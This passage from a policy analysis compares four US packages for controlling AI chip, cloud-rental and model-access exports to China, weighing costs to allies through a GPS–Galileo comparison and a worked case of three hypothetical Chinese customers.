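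The arrangement avoids distillation because the Chinese firm would receive a list of flaws in its own code without ever querying the model. But the firm would have to show that code to an American company, and Beijing has already accused Nvidia of hiding backdoors in a chip. American spies would lose some of the flaws they rely on, and Chinese officials would suspect them of keeping the best ones. The offer has also lost much of its value since Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, because a Chinese bank can now run on its own machines a model that builds complete attacks. To be worth much, such an offer has to come soon after an American developer moves ahead.

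Officials who want to restrict only dangerous abilities have to find them before customers do, and a general-purpose model may have some that nobody tested for. They also have to keep updating a list of dangerous users as those users set up new companies. The package also does nothing about Chinese training, so a laboratory that isn't on the list could buy chips, rent clusters and later publish a model with the abilities that Washington had withheld.

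### What allies pay

The June directive hurt allies more than China, where Anthropic's models were already off limits. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe how quickly competitors tried to profit. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and a Japanese developer advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The order can't have caused these releases, because training a model takes longer than that, but it gave their makers a strong selling point.

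Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts a more lasting arrangement in which different countries receive different versions of the same American model. A British hospital might then defend its network with a weaker model than an American hospital uses, although both face the same attackers. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on AI policy, that countries without frontier developers can expect most of AI's risks and few of its benefits.

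Europe has faced this before with satellite navigation. The United States built GPS for its armed forces and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres, until President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000. But Washington could still deny the signal to a region in wartime. European governments built their own system, Galileo, over the Pentagon's objections. President Chirac of France warned that without it Europeans would become vassals of the United States. Ministers approved development in 2002, and Galileo began offering services in 2016, after more than €10 billion of spending.

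Restoring the full GPS signal hadn't won back Europe's trust, and lifting the June directive after 18 days may not have done so either. But Europe kept using GPS. The two sides agreed in 2004 to make their signals compatible, and most phones now use both systems, so the United States kept its users even though it lost its monopoly.

Galileo would be harder to repeat in AI. A navigation satellite is still useful years after its design is finished, while a model falls behind within months. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite estimates that the cost of developing a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If that continued, the cost would rise at least 32-fold during the five years a country might take to build a rival to today's best models. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own servers and keep open-weight models in reserve.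 The last recommendation should worry Washington, because a European bank can download a Chinese model immediately, whereas Europe had to build Galileo itself.

Leicht suggests that allies offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. A company that broke its promise would lose power to an expensive data centre. The deal would offer less protection against an order like the one in June, which gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Leicht expects American companies with money at stake to lobby against such orders, but that could take weeks, which is too slow for a hospital that is under attack and needs its software the same night.

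The US government could avoid most of these costs by restricting customers based on who owns them and by exempting allied countries in advance. Neither step would weaken a policy aimed at China.

### The packages under the five tests

| Test | Restrict chips, sell tokens | Sell chips, withhold best models | Restrict every route | Restrict named abilities and users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it denies | Large-scale training | The best American models | Both | A few dangerous tools |
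| Whom to identify | Owners of chip buyers and renters; distillers | Military chip users; owners of token customers | The owner of every customer | Listed users and anyone acting for them |
| Whether it can be reversed | Token sales can stop at once | Shipped chips can't come back | Customers may not return | Token sales can stop at once, but chips can't come back |
| Cost to sellers and allies | Lost chip sales | Low for Nvidia; high for allies if the rule covers all foreigners | Highest | Lowest |
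| What the buyer can get elsewhere | Huawei chips, in short supply | Chinese models some months behind | The same chips and models | Chinese models with some of the same abilities |

The last row favours restricting chips. China's developers can offer a substitute for most American models, but its factories can't yet make enough chips. Restricting tokens as well would add little unless providers failed to control distillation. Washington may never choose any of the four in pure form, and Rhodium Group thinks a middle path is more likely than either deal-making or strict enforcement.

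### Three Chinese customers

Suppose three Chinese customers each ask for H200s, the use of H100s in Malaysia and an API account. A hospital group wants to read scans and summarise patients' records. A frontier laboratory wants to train its next flagship model. A military contractor wants to write targeting software for drones. The hospital group and the contractor each ask for 100 of each chip, and the laboratory asks for 10,000 of each.

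Under American rules in December 2026, the hospital and the laboratory could each get a case-by-case review for the H200s, but the contractor could not. The laboratory's rental would need a licence because it is far above the threshold of 12 million TPP. The hospital's and contractor's rentals are below the threshold, at about 1.6 million TPP each, but a supplier that knew of the contractor's military work might have to refuse under other rules. OpenAI and Anthropic would not serve any of the three.

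The packages would treat them as follows, assuming that officials know who they are:

| Customer | Restrict chips, sell tokens | Sell chips, withhold best models | Restrict every route | Restrict named abilities and users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | Rental and tokens | Chips, rental and tokens from older models | Nothing | Everything except dangerous models |
| Frontier laboratory | Tokens, with limits against distillation | Chips, rental and tokens from older models | Nothing | The same as the hospital, unless officials list it |
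| Military contractor | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Every package bars the contractor, but the packages differ in what officials have to find out. If the United States restricts every route, officials only need to know that the customer is Chinese. Under the other packages, they need to know that the customer works for the military, which company records may not show. They can't tell from the size of the order, because the hospital asked for exactly the same amount. Knowing that a customer is a hospital doesn't rule out a military link either, since China's armed forces run their own hospitals.

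Suppose 1,000 Chinese companies apply, ten of them secretly work for the military, and the checks catch eight. The selective packages would let the other two through. Restricting every route would stop those two too, unless they had also hidden their nationality, but it would turn away the 990 companies that do no military work.

Officials also need different facts for each product. Before approving the hospital's chips, they would have to be confident that it won't resell them to the laboratory, and they would have to keep checking for years. For a rental, they would need to know who owns the customer and how much it rents from other operators, because the laboratory could divide its 10,000 chips among 14 unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at each. An API provider could see the requests. Thousands of questions about drone guidance from a supposed hospital would stand out,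 and so would a systematic effort to collect worked solutions.

The laboratory is the hardest case for the package that restricts named users. It isn't a military company, and its chatbot may be harmless, but it could sell its next model to the contractor or publish the weights for anyone to use. Officials would have to decide whether to list it for something it might do later. The September advisory on distillation already names six of China's leading developers.

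The hospital may not want to buy tokens, the product Washington would most like to sell it. Tokens are the safest product for the United States because the provider sees every request, but the hospital has good reason not to send patients' records to an American server, and Chinese law restricts sending such data abroad. The hospital would probably prefer to download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 and run it on a few Huawei servers of its own, which none of the four packages would prevent.
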